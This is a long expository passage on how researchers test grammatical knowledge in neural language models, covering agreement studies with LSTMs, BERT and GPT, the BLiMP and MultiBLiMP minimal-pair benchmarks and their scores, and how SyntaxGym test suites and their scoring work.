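Gulordava and colleagues also ran their English LSTM on the 2016 test sentences, after removing 187 that were in its training text. It came close to the supervised LSTM of Linzen and colleagues. So they too found that next-word prediction can teach agreement, and they added evidence that the models do not learn it only from which nouns and verbs go together. (Hu, Gauthier and colleagues later tested the same English model on the SyntaxGym suites.)

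Their results on perplexity are compatible with those of Kuncoro and colleagues, although they look different. Across 68 versions of the LSTM in each language, models with lower perplexity were usually better at agreement, with correlations ranging from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. A badly trained model tends to do poorly on both perplexity and agreement, but small differences in perplexity between good models are a poor guide to how well they handle grammar.

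Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, found that recurrent networks also learn agreement in sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process. The success of LSTMs on agreement tests therefore doesn't show that they learn grammar as people do.

### BERT and the words after the verb

Google's BERT is a transformer, but unlike the models described so far, it learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave it whole sentences from the 2016 test with only the verb hidden. BERT chose the correct form in 96% to 97% of cases, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, the two versions of BERT scored 83% and 80%, compared with 74% for the LSTM.

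Goldberg had expected attention to do worse than an LSTM, because attention represents word order only through a label for each word's position. He warned that his results were not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because BERT had learned from more text and he had left out some sentences. These included sentences with *is* or *are*, which he excluded because a noun after the verb can reveal whether the verb is singular or plural (*are teachers*).

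The main objection is that BERT had access to the rest of the sentence. In *The game that the guard hates ___ bad*, a left-to-right model must infer that the relative clause has ended and that the next verb belongs to "game". *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019) suggests that the later words make this much easier. If the sentence is almost over, the hidden word is the last place the main verb could be.

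In *Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"*, Wolf (2019) tested the objection by removing everything after the hidden verb. BERT's accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences with attractors fell to 82% for the smaller version and to 76–78% for the larger. This supports the objection, but the drop may overstate the effect because BERT was trained on complete sentences.

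OpenAI's first GPT model gives a fairer comparison because it reads only from left to right. It scored 82% with one attractor and 70% with four. On the nonsense sentences it scored 73%, about the same as Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM. These results gave little reason to think that a transformer's direct access to the subject improved its agreement, although the training data also differed, with GPT trained on books and the best LSTMs on Wikipedia.

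Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on the same French Wikipedia text and tested them on a rule harder than subject–verb agreement. In *les offres que le directeur a acceptées* ("the offers that the director has accepted"), the participle "acceptées" has to agree with the object "offres", which comes before it. On about 68,000 sentences from books, the transformers correctly chose singular or plural 93.5% of the time and the LSTMs 80.8%.

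### Attraction errors in people and during training

People make attraction errors too. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, give the example "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated". Participants in their experiments heard the beginning of a sentence, such as *The key to the cabinets*, then repeated and completed it. According to *Implicit Prosody and Cue-based Retrieval*, the participants made far more errors after a plural attractor than after a singular one. Van Schijndel and colleagues note that people's error rates approach 25% in some contexts.

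The supervised LSTM of 2016 showed this asymmetry only weakly, with error rates of 6.5% for plural attractors and 5.4% for singular ones. Recent transformers show it more clearly. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a plural attractor after a singular subject lowered the surprisal of the incorrect plural verb by 2.4 bits, which makes the error about five times as probable. The effect was much smaller with a plural subject and a singular attractor. An attractor can make an error more likely even when the model still prefers the correct verb, and a count of right and wrong choices would miss this.

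Attraction errors also come and go as a transformer learns. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett tested saved copies of the PolyPythia models from different points in training on constructed sentences such as *The athletes near the bike know*. The models have between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Each size comes in ten versions with different random starting points and orders of training text, so a pattern that recurs across them is unlikely to be an accident.

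At first, the models gave a higher probability to whichever verb form was more common, regardless of the subject. They almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are". With most other verbs they gave the plural a higher probability, because forms like "admire" are more common than forms like "admires".

Very early in training, between roughly steps 128 and 512, the noun just before the verb began to affect which verb form the models chose. They started to choose "are" after plural subjects, but also after singular subjects followed by a plural attractor. They had previously got the second kind of sentence right by always choosing "is", so their accuracy on it fell sharply while it rose on others. After that, the models improved on every type of sentence until the end of training.

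Most of this is not visible in the average score, which barely changed at first because gains on some sentences cancelled losses on others. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common each word is, then which words follow each other, and then longer patterns. This would explain why attraction errors appear just as the models start to use context. However, the study was exploratory and covered only English sentences with an attractor in a prepositional phrase.

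Pythia-1b still makes some agreement errors, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia tends to prefer the wrong form only for verbs that are unlikely in that position anyway. The model would therefore rarely produce such an error unless it was run at a high temperature.

### What corpus sentences can isolate

Corpus sentences are good for measuring how often a model gets agreement right in the language people write. Researchers can also sort them by number of attractors, distance between subject and verb, or type of clause to find failures that are not visible in an average. Corpus sentences are much less useful for explaining why a model succeeds, because hard sentences differ from easy ones in several ways at once.

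In the French experiment, Li and colleagues tried four simple rules on their test sentences, such as matching the participle to the first noun or to the last noun before it. The last-noun rule was right 88.6% of the time, more often than the LSTMs. On the 3,149 sentences where all four rules gave the wrong answer, the LSTMs scored 34.9% and the transformers 74.1%. When the researchers shuffled the words before the participle, the transformers' score on these sentences fell to 32.6%. The transformers must therefore have been using word order in a way that none of the four rules captures.

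This kind of sorting excludes only the shortcuts researchers have thought of, and it soon leaves few sentences to test. The English nonsense test has only nine sentence pairs with two attractors, so BERT's 89% on them means eight correct answers. Some errors are also unrelated to finding the subject. One of the 2016 sentences reads "5 paragraphs is pretty lengthy". The writer treats the paragraphs as a single length, so predicting a plural verb counts as an error.

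Researchers cannot tell how much an attractor hurts a model's performance by comparing two different Wikipedia sentences, because the sentences also differ in length, vocabulary and subject matter. Writing the sentences themselves lets researchers isolate the effect by changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" and keeping every other word the same. They can use templates to produce thousands of such sentences.

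## Grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs built from templates

A template is a sentence pattern with open slots and a list of words for each slot. A program fills the slots and changes one detail in each sentence to make an ungrammatical partner. This produces many examples of constructions that are rare in real text. The best-known test of this kind, BLiMP, covers 67 contrasts in English. Transformers do very well on most of them but fail on a few, and a training experiment from 2026 suggests that some of the failures come from a lack of examples in the training text.

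### From a template to a score

Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, wrote their templates as small grammars. The one for simple agreement has four rules:

- sentence → determiner + subject + verb
- determiner → *the*
- subject → *author*, *pilot*, …
- verb → *laughs*, *smiles*, …

Changing the verb form turns *The author laughs* into the ungrammatical \**The author laugh*. Ten subject nouns, each in the singular and plural, and seven verbs give 140 such pairs. Longer templates give far more, and the whole set has about 350,000 pairs. Separate word lists for people and things prevent sentences like *The apple laughs*.

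A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence $s^+$ a higher probability than the ungrammatical sentence $s^-$. Its accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs that it passes:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[P(s_i^+) > P(s_i^-)\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so guessing gives 50%. (SyntaxGym's criterion is often stricter, because an item can require several comparisons to come out right.)

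The tests on Wikipedia sentences compared only two forms of one verb. Marvin and Linzen compared whole sentences because some contrasts can't be reduced to a choice between two words in the same context. *No students have ever lived here* and \**Most students have ever lived here* differ in their first word, but the second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at "ever".

### An LSTM compared with people

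Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM on 90 million words of Wikipedia, using the settings of Gulordava and colleagues. They also showed the pairs to people online, who chose the more acceptable sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for most of the constructions:

| Construction | Example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The author laughs / \*laugh* | 94 | 96 |
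| Agreement inside a reported clause | *The bankers knew the officer smiles / \*smile* | 99 | 93 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | *The farmer near the parents smiles / \*smile* | 57 | 85 |
| Agreement across a subject relative clause | *The officers that love the skater smile / \*smiles* | 56 | 88 |
| Agreement across an object relative clause | *The farmer that the parents love swims / \*swim* | 50 | 85 |
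| Agreement inside an object relative clause | *The farmer that the parents love / \*loves swims* | 84 | 78 |
| Simple reflexive | *The senators embarrassed themselves / \*herself* | 83 | 96 |
| Reflexive across a relative clause | *The manager that the architects like doubted himself / \*themselves* | 55 | 87 |
| Simple negative polarity item | *No / \*Most students have ever lived here* | 40 | 98 |

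The LSTM did about as well as people when the subject was right next to the verb, even if another noun came first. When a phrase or clause separated them, it did little better than chance.

The LSTM's overall accuracy on object relative clauses was 50%, the same as guessing, but it varied with whether the nouns were singular or plural. When both nouns were singular, the LSTM chose the correct verb 83% of the time. In sentences like *The authors that the minister likes laugh*, where the subject is plural and the other noun singular, it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 77% for people. It seems to have favoured singular verbs in general and also to have matched the verb to the wrong noun.

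These scores are much worse than those of Kuncoro and colleagues' LSTM on Wikipedia sentences with attractors. Vocabulary probably explains part of the gap. On simple agreement, Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was right every time with "is" and "are" but only 60% of the time with "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises such tests for relying on a few hand-chosen verbs. It tested a wider range of verbs and found that models still struggled with agreement for unlikely verbs but were very likely to produce a correct form when they chose the verb themselves.

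The polarity items revealed a weakness in the test. A simple model based on sequences of up to five words got only 6% of the simplest pairs right, probably because "most students" is more common than "no students". The LSTM typically gave "ever" a higher probability in the grammatical sentence, but not by enough to make up for the less common opening. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that these pairs were hard to interpret.

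### BLiMP

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) extended the method to much more of English grammar in *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It contains 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 sentence pairs that test one grammatical contrast. A program generates the pairs by filling templates from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 words, compared with fewer than 200 in Marvin and Linzen's test.

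The table lists the 12 groups, with the number of paradigms and the percentage of correct choices for each. The LSTM is from Gulordava and colleagues, and the GPT-2 version has 774 million parameters.

| Group | Paradigms | Example | LSTM | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | 2 | *Many girls insulted themselves / \*herself* | 91.7 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | 9 | *Rose wasn't disturbing / \*boasting Mark* | 73.2 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
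| Binding | 7 | *Carlos said that Lori helped him / \*himself* | 73.5 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Control and raising | 5 | *There was bound / \*unable to be a fish escaping* | 67.0 | 80.5 | 83.9 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | *Rachelle had bought that chair / \*chairs* | 85.4 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Ellipsis | 2 | *Brad passed one big museum and Eva passed several / \*… one museum and Eva passed several big* | 67.6 | 86.6 | 85.0 |
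| Filler–gap | 7 | *Brett knew what / \*that many waiters find* | 73.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Irregular forms | 2 | *Aaron broke / \*broken the unicycle* | 89.1 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Islands | 8 | *Which bikes is John fixing? / \*Which is John fixing bikes?* | 46.6 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| Negative polarity items | 7 | *The truck has clearly / \*ever tipped over* | 51.7 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | 4 | *No boy knew fewer than / \*at most six guys* | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |
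| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | *These casseroles disgust / \*disgusts Kayla* | 80.1 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| All | 67 | | 69.8 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

A 5-gram model scored 61.2% overall. Transformer-XL, an early transformer, scored 69.6%, almost the same as the LSTM. Both had learned from roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia, whereas GPT-2 had learned from about 8 billion words of web text. Warstadt and colleagues therefore thought the amount of training text mattered more than the model's design.

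They also tried to predict how much text the weaker models would need. Each doubling of the training text raised the LSTM's score on islands by only about 0.36 percentage points. At that rate, they estimated, it would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands and polarity items. But the trend did not predict other models' scores well. It predicts a score of about 49% on islands with 8 billion words of training text, but GPT-2 scored 70.6%.

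The human figure of 88.6% is the accuracy of individual online workers. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from every paradigm, and the majority agreed with BLiMP's answer on 96.4% of pairs. A model that scores 90% is therefore more accurate than one person making quick choices but less so than the combined judgement of twenty. BLiMP follows mainstream American English, so it marks *Suzy don't lie* as wrong even though the sentence is correct in some dialects.

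Some of the sentences are odd, such as *Sam ran around some glaciers*. Warstadt and colleagues argue that this should not affect the comparison, because both sentences in a pair are equally implausible. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) also objects that the templates often produce little variety in structure. Their argument doesn't address this objection, which matters because a thousand pairs with the same structure are much weaker evidence than a thousand with varied structures.

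Faulty pairs are difficult to remove automatically. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared the judgements of people and language models on three sets of minimal pairs. The models missed most of the pairs that people rejected, and they tended to flag pairs that other models got wrong. Using a model to clean up a test can therefore raise scores by removing difficult pairs.

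A high score on one paradigm can also be misleading. The LSTM scored 97% on pairs such as *Danielle finds out that / \*who many organizations have alarmed Chad*, but 14% on long-distance pairs where "who" or "what" was correct and "that" was wrong. A model that always favoured "that" would produce a similar pattern without having learned anything about gaps, so researchers need several related paradigms to tell whether a model has learned the rule.

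### Scores since GPT-2

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers that had appeared by July 2025. Of these, 25 gave English BLiMP scores. The best transformer, RoBERTa-large, matched or exceeded the individual human score in 7 of the 11 categories compared.

The typical model is weaker, especially on phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning. The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, argument structure, polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Ellipsis was an exception, but BLiMP tests only a narrow form of it, which may be easy.

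These medians describe the published research better than they describe current models. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review. RoBERTa is one of these variants, and like BERT it uses context from both sides of a word. Graichen and colleagues found that such models tend to score higher on BLiMP.

The overall BLiMP score of left-to-right models has hardly risen since 2019. Renduchintala and Bhatia report 84.16% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. That is less than three points above GPT-2's score. The best entry in the first BabyLM competition, where models train on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters, scored 86%. The overall score is evidently of little use for ranking strong models.

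Llama's results varied widely around its average. It scored 49.6% on *It's herself who Karen criticized / \*who criticized Karen* and 49.9% on the questions about *Anna's praising the teacher*. Individual people scored only 61% on the latter, so those sentences are hard for people too.

### A contrast that large models still get wrong

One of the weak paradigms, "only_npi_scope", tests whether "only" is in the right place to license "ever":

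- *Only those doctors who Karla respects ever conceal many snakes.*
- \**Those doctors who only Karla respects ever conceal many snakes.*

In the first sentence, "only" applies to the whole subject, and its scope includes "ever". In the second, it applies just to Karla, inside the clause that describes the doctors. Both sentences contain the same words, so a model cannot identify the grammatical one by checking whether "only" appears before "ever".

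Llama 3 scored 63.8% on this paradigm, and individual people scored 72%. GPT-2 had scored 85% in the original BLiMP tests, so a larger model is not necessarily better. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens, and it scored only 20.9%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so this model must have systematically favoured the ungrammatical sentence.

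Whole-sentence scoring may explain the low score. In an invented example, "ever" is 4 bits less surprising in the correct sentence, but the rarer opening "Only those doctors" adds 6 bits. If the rest is equal, the correct sentence is 2 bits more surprising overall, so the model gives the wrong sentence 2² = 4 times its probability, even though it treats "ever" correctly. Marvin and Linzen saw this happen with their polarity items, but nobody has shown that it is the cause here.

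### Adding examples to the training text

Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the small model failed because it had seen too few examples. They chose the nine paradigms with its lowest scores, all below 50%. For each one, they replaced 1% of the training text with passages written by another language model, GPT-OSS 120B, and trained a new model from scratch. The passages imitated many kinds of writing, from news to recipes, and contained about 3,000 sentences with the relevant construction. They kept everything else about the training the same.

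The table shows some of the results, in percent. "Other synthetic text" is a comparison model whose extra 1% did not target any construction.

| Paradigm | Original text | Other synthetic text | Targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "only_npi_scope" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| *It's herself who …* | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| Questions with *Anna's praising …* | 40.4 | 31.3 | 52.2 |
| "Who" or "what" against "that", with a distant gap | 23.8 | 24.6 | 41.2 |
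| Reflexive after a relative clause | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Scores rose on eight of the nine paradigms, though two of the eight stayed below 50%. The clearest success was on the paradigm with sentences like *It's herself who Karen criticized*, where about 30 example sentences raised the score from 37.2% to 72.3%, well above Llama's 49.6%. Evidently the small model could learn this distinction, but the original text contained too little evidence of it.

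It is less clear that the models learned general rules. The synthetic sentences followed the same patterns as the test sentences, so a model could improve by learning that sentences of the form "Only … who … ever" occur. BLiMP has a similar paradigm with "not" instead of "only". Learning the general rule about where a licensor must be should have raised the score on that paradigm too, but the score fell from about 63% to 49.4%. Untargeted synthetic text also lowered it, to 46.9%, so the targeted sentences may not have caused the fall, but they helped little or not at all.

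The gains also did not rise steadily with the amount of targeted text. On "only_npi_scope", replacing 0.01% of the text gave a score of 41.9%, replacing 0.1% gave 31.0%, and replacing 1% gave 69.4%. Text aimed at an unrelated construction with "there" raised the score to 45.4%. The paper gives one score per condition and does not show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so only the largest gains are convincing.

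The paradigm that did not improve has pairs such as *A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / \*herself*. The pronoun must match "actresses", but "Alice" is closer. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that the distance and the nearby distractor may make this construction especially hard to learn.

Larger models do not have the same difficulty. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which controls how common the words in BLiMP's constructions are, seven models averaged 81.0% on this contrast with common words and 90.4% with the rarest ones. The failure therefore probably comes more from the model being small and trained on little text than from a weakness of transformers in general.

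The evidence is less clear on whether rare words make grammar harder. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, sorted existing test pairs by how common their words were. The largest GPT-2 scored 96% on subject–verb agreement with common words and 71% with rare ones, and its score on relative clauses fell from 89% to 41%. The seven models in *FreqBLiMP* lost only two or three points on regular subject–verb agreement. The difference may be because newer models know rare words better. Existing pairs with rare words could also be harder in other ways, so it is better to build new pairs with controlled vocabulary.

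### Progress and decline during training

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, tracked how ten models performed on all 67 paradigms during training. They trained four of the models themselves, with 3 to 11 million parameters, and the other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion. They tested each model at 19 points during a single pass through its training text, more than half of them in the first 10%.

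The most common curve rose quickly and then levelled off. But 27% of the curves for the tiny models and 22% of those for Pythia were what the researchers call "ill-behaved". In these cases, accuracy declined after an early peak or never settled. (They assigned the shapes partly by eye, so the exact percentages are approximate.)

Some paradigms in the same group had almost mirror-image curves, particularly in the smaller models. As one improved, the other got worse, and the group's average barely changed. Michaelov and Arnett found the same kind of cancellation in subject–verb agreement. If two paradigms have opposite correct answers, any general shift towards one word or form will improve results on one paradigm and worsen them on the other.

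More training does not always correct the error. When Renduchintala and Bhatia trained their small GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens, its accuracy on *It's herself who Karen criticized* rose and then fell to 36.2%, slightly below the 37.2% of the model trained on 100 million tokens. Thirty suitable sentences helped more with this contrast than nearly 10 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

### Minimal pairs in other languages

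Researchers have made similar tests for languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Dutch. *RuBLiMP* (2024), which presents the Russian test, lists several ways to build the pairs besides writing new templates, such as translating English ones, collecting examples from linguistics papers and altering sentences from corpora.

In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) made 128,321 pairs in 101 languages by altering real sentences from treebanks, collections of text in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure. Their program finds a subject and its verb, then looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender. All the pairs test agreement between a subject and a verb or participle.

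The program must also check that the altered sentence is ungrammatical. For each language, it measures how often the verb matches the subject and discards a contrast if the match is clearly too unreliable. In the Dutch treebanks, 98.9% of plural subjects that come before the verb have a plural verb. In Turkish, only 16.1% do, because a singular verb is also correct, so a test that counted the singular as an error would penalise good models.

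Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models. The best two, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, each averaged 90.2%. They scored about 99% in English, but only 81.1% and 78.3% respectively in the least common 60% of the languages. Goldfish models, which have 125 million parameters and are each trained on a single language, were significantly better than every other model in 14 languages. A large model can evidently be weak at the grammar of a language that makes up a tiny part of its training text.

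Attractors reduced the models' confidence in the correct form, but distance between subject and verb did not. Linzen and colleagues found much the same in 2016. The models also failed more often when the correct form was split into more tokens than the incorrect one, a difference unrelated to syntax.

In October 2026, Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used a newer version of the test on six families of open models. They compared base models with versions that had received further training to follow instructions. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest model in each family, with languages grouped by how much text they have on the web:

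| Amount of web text | Languages | Base models | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| High | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Medium | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| Low or none | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

The last group includes ancient languages such as Gothic and Hittite. Its drop of 2.8 points is the smallest, but these models started only 15.3 points above chance. They lost about 18% of that advantage, compared with 7% in the languages with the most text. Part of the drop may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the sentences to the further-trained models in a chat format and to the base models as plain text. Asking the models directly which sentence is correct is a separate method and gives different results.

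Agreement is also one of the easier parts of grammar to test. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" and notes that models have scored as low as 17% on Japanese pairs with long-distance dependencies. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items in many of the same languages. In Slovak, six models averaged 80.7% on these pairs, compared with 90.3% on agreement. A high MultiBLiMP score in a language is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the rest of the language's grammar.

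## How a SyntaxGym test suite works

SyntaxGym compares surprisal only at chosen words, whereas BLiMP compares whole sentences. To pass most SyntaxGym items, a model must get two or three comparisons right, so these items are harder to pass by luck or by always favouring the same word.

### The platform and its tools

Testing a model's grammar requires designing controlled sentences and running large models, and few people can do both. *SyntaxGym* (Gauthier, Hu and colleagues, 2020) presented a website where linguists could write tests in a browser form and engineers could submit models. The site ran every test on every model and displayed the results, from overall scores down to the surprisal of each part of a sentence. It opened with eight models and 33 test suites, nearly all adapted from earlier studies.

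They also released two command-line tools that did the same work on a user's own computer. The first, lm-zoo, gave every model the same interface. Models differ in how they split text into tokens and treat unknown words, so lm-zoo packaged each one with the software it needed in a Docker container, which runs the same way on any machine. The second, syntaxgym, assembled a suite's sentences, collected the model's surprisals and checked them against the suite's predictions.

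The test sentences are still available, but the software for running them has become harder to use. The lab behind the project archived the code of the second tool, cpllab's *SyntaxGym Core*, in February 2024 and now describes it as unsupported. A later version, the MIT Computational Psycholinguistics Laboratory's *syntaxgym* dataset, covers 31 suites and is hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. It relies on a loading script, however, and Hugging Face's software stopped running such scripts in version 4.0.0. A forum thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, suggests installing an older version of that software. In 2026 the easiest starting point is probably cpllab's *syntaxgym_sentences*, a plain file of the 2020 sentences, although users have to compute and compare the surprisals with their own code.

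### Regions, conditions, items and predictions

The smallest part of a test suite is a region, a stretch of text that can contain one word, several words or none. *The farmer near the clerks knows many people* has seven regions: "The", "farmer", "near", "the", "clerks", "knows" and "many people". A condition is a version of the sentence in which certain regions take a particular form, such as a singular subject with a plural verb. An item is a group of sentences with the same vocabulary, one for each condition. The next item in this suite has the same four conditions but replaces the farmer and clerks with a manager and architects.

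A prediction states which surprisals should be higher than which if a model has learned the rule. The author of a suite writes it as a formula. For *The woman plays / \*play the guitar*, SyntaxGym's *Test suite JSON representation* gives this one:

`(2;%mismatch%) > (2;%match%)`

The formula means that region 2, the verb, should have a higher surprisal in the "mismatch" condition than in the "match" condition. If a region contains several tokens, the program adds up their surprisals. Formulas can also add and subtract surprisals and join comparisons with "and" or "or".

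The farmer item needs two comparisons. The surprisals in this table are invented:

| Subject | Sentence up to the verb | Surprisal of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | *The farmer near the clerks knows* | 7 bits |
| Singular | \**The farmer near the clerks know* | 9 bits |
| Plural | *The farmers near the clerk know* | 6 bits |
| Plural | \**The farmers near the clerk knows* | 10 bits |

The model passes because "knows" is less surprising than "know" after the singular subject and more surprising after the plural one. If "know" had only 6 bits of surprisal in the second row because of "clerks", the model would fail the item even with the plural half correct, since there is no partial credit. The words "many people" do not affect the result.

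A model that guessed would win each comparison half the time and both of them a quarter of the time, so guessing passes 25% of items. A model that always preferred "know", whatever the subject, would do even worse. It would win every plural comparison and lose every singular one, so it would pass no items at all. (Hu and colleagues, who published the first results from the suites, write that a model like this would score 50%. That is true of the separate comparisons but not of the items.)

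### A garden path in four conditions

A reader can mistake "kicked" for the main verb in *The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home*. Adding "who was" before "kicked" prevents this, and so does replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", which cannot be the main verb because the past tense is "forgot". Using neither change, either one, or both gives four conditions, and all four sentences are grammatical.

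The prediction concerns only the surprisal *S* of "found":

$$S_{\text{kicked}} > S_{\text{who was kicked}}$$

$$S_{\text{kicked}} > S_{\text{forgotten}}$$

$$S_{\text{kicked}} - S_{\text{who was kicked}} > S_{\text{forgotten}} - S_{\text{who was forgotten}}$$

The first two inequalities mean that each change should make "found" easier to predict. The third describes a statistical interaction. Adding "who was" should help more with "kicked" than with "forgotten", because "forgotten" already prevents the misreading.

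Here are invented surprisals for two models:

| Sentence up to "found" | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *The child kicked in the chaos found* | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| *The child who was kicked in the chaos found* | 7 bits | 9 bits |
| *The child forgotten in the chaos found* | 8 bits | 10 bits |
| *The child who was forgotten in the chaos found* | 6 bits | 6 bits |

Model 1 passes. "Found" is most surprising in the first sentence, and "who was" lowers its surprisal by 5 bits after "kicked" but by only 2 after "forgotten". Model 2 meets the first two inequalities but fails the third, because "who was" lowers the surprisal by 3 bits with "kicked" and by 4 with "forgotten". "Forgotten" can't be misread as the main verb, so the 4-bit drop must have another cause, perhaps a general preference for relative clauses that begin with "who was". The same preference could account for the 3-bit drop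 with "kicked", so that drop is not evidence that the model had taken "kicked" as the main verb.

The interaction also makes the result independent of how common "found" is, since the critical word is the same in all four sentences.

If every order of the four surprisals is equally likely, guessing passes between 25% and 33% of items, a little more than the under 25% given by Hu and colleagues. The surprisals can fall in 24 orders, and in eight of these the first sentence has a higher surprisal than both the second and the third. In six of the eight, the third inequality follows automatically. In the other two, where the fourth sentence has the lowest surprisal, whether the inequality holds depends on the size of the gaps between the surprisals.

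### From items to a score

A model's accuracy on a suite is the share of items on which the whole prediction holds. Gauthier and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 on the suite that contains sentences like the one about the child. It passed 22 of 28 items:

$$\frac{22}{28} = 0.786 = 78.6\%$$

The syntactic generalization score, or SG score, is the average of these accuracies over all $K$ suites:

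$$\mathrm{SG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{items passed in suite } k}{\text{items in suite } k}$$

Every suite has the same weight in this average, however many items it contains, so constructions with more suites count for more. Reflexive pronouns have six suites and subject–verb agreement has three, so reflexives count twice as much.

### The six circuits

Hu and colleagues sorted the suites into six groups, which they call circuits, according to the kind of processing each construction seems to require. They did not look inside any model to form these groups. In research on the inner workings of models, a circuit is instead a set of parts that carry out a task together.

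| Circuit | Suites | Constructions | Comparisons per item | Pass rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 3 | Subject and verb, separated by a prepositional phrase or a relative clause | 2 | 25% |
| Licensing | 10 | Negative polarity items (4 suites), reflexive pronouns (6) | 3 for polarity items, 2 for reflexives | 21% and 25% |
| Garden-path effects | 6 | *The child kicked …* (2), *As the ship crossed …* (4) | 3 | 25–33% |
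| Gross syntactic expectation | 4 | Opening clauses with words such as "after" | 2 | 25% |
| Centre embedding | 2 | *The painting that the artist painted deteriorated* | 1 | 50% |
| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | Filler–gap dependencies (6), pseudo-clefts (2) | 2 for filler–gap, 1 for pseudo-clefts | 25% and 50% |

(For polarity items, Hu and colleagues give a guessing rate of 5/32, or 16%. But 5 of the 24 possible orders satisfy the prediction, which makes 21%.)

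The second kind of garden path uses sentences such as *As the ship crossed the waters remained blue and calm*. The reader takes "the waters" as the object of "crossed" until "remained" appears. A comma after "crossed" prevents this, and so does replacing "crossed" with "drifted", which takes no object. Two of the four suites instead give "crossed" its own object, "the sea".

**Gross syntactic expectation** is a model's expectation of a large unit, such as a whole clause. *The minister praised the building* is a complete sentence, but *After the minister praised the building* needs a main clause. The word "after" should therefore make a full stop more surprising at that point and a second clause, such as "it started to rain", less surprising. In harder versions of the suite, the descriptions of the minister and the building are longer, so a model has to maintain the expectation over more words.

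**Pseudo-clefts** are sentences such as *What the worker repaired was the plane* and *What the worker did was board the plane*. The sentence needs a noun phrase after "repaired" and normally needs a verb phrase after "did". But *What the worker did was the plane* is acceptable if "did" means something like "fixed", so Hu and colleagues don't require a model to get both right. They add up the surprisals of the two mismatched sentences and require only that the total be higher than for the two matched ones. This is fairer but makes the item easier to pass by chance.

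Five suites also have a second version with extra words before the critical region, as in *The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated*. Both versions test the same prediction, so a lower score on the second shows that the extra words disrupted the model.

An experiment in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) partly supports the grouping. Kumon and Yanaka copied the activity of single components between paired sentences, as Yao and colleagues had done for agreement. In Pythia-1b, the same few attention heads in the middle layers mattered for all seven filler–gap constructions, including a kind of pseudo-cleft. The eight constructions with polarity items had no such shared mechanism. Hu and colleagues' licensing circuit, which groups polarity items with reflexive pronouns, may therefore reflect how linguists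 classify sentences more than a single ability of the model. However, the experiment did not use SyntaxGym's test sentences or cover reflexives.

### Where the designs came from

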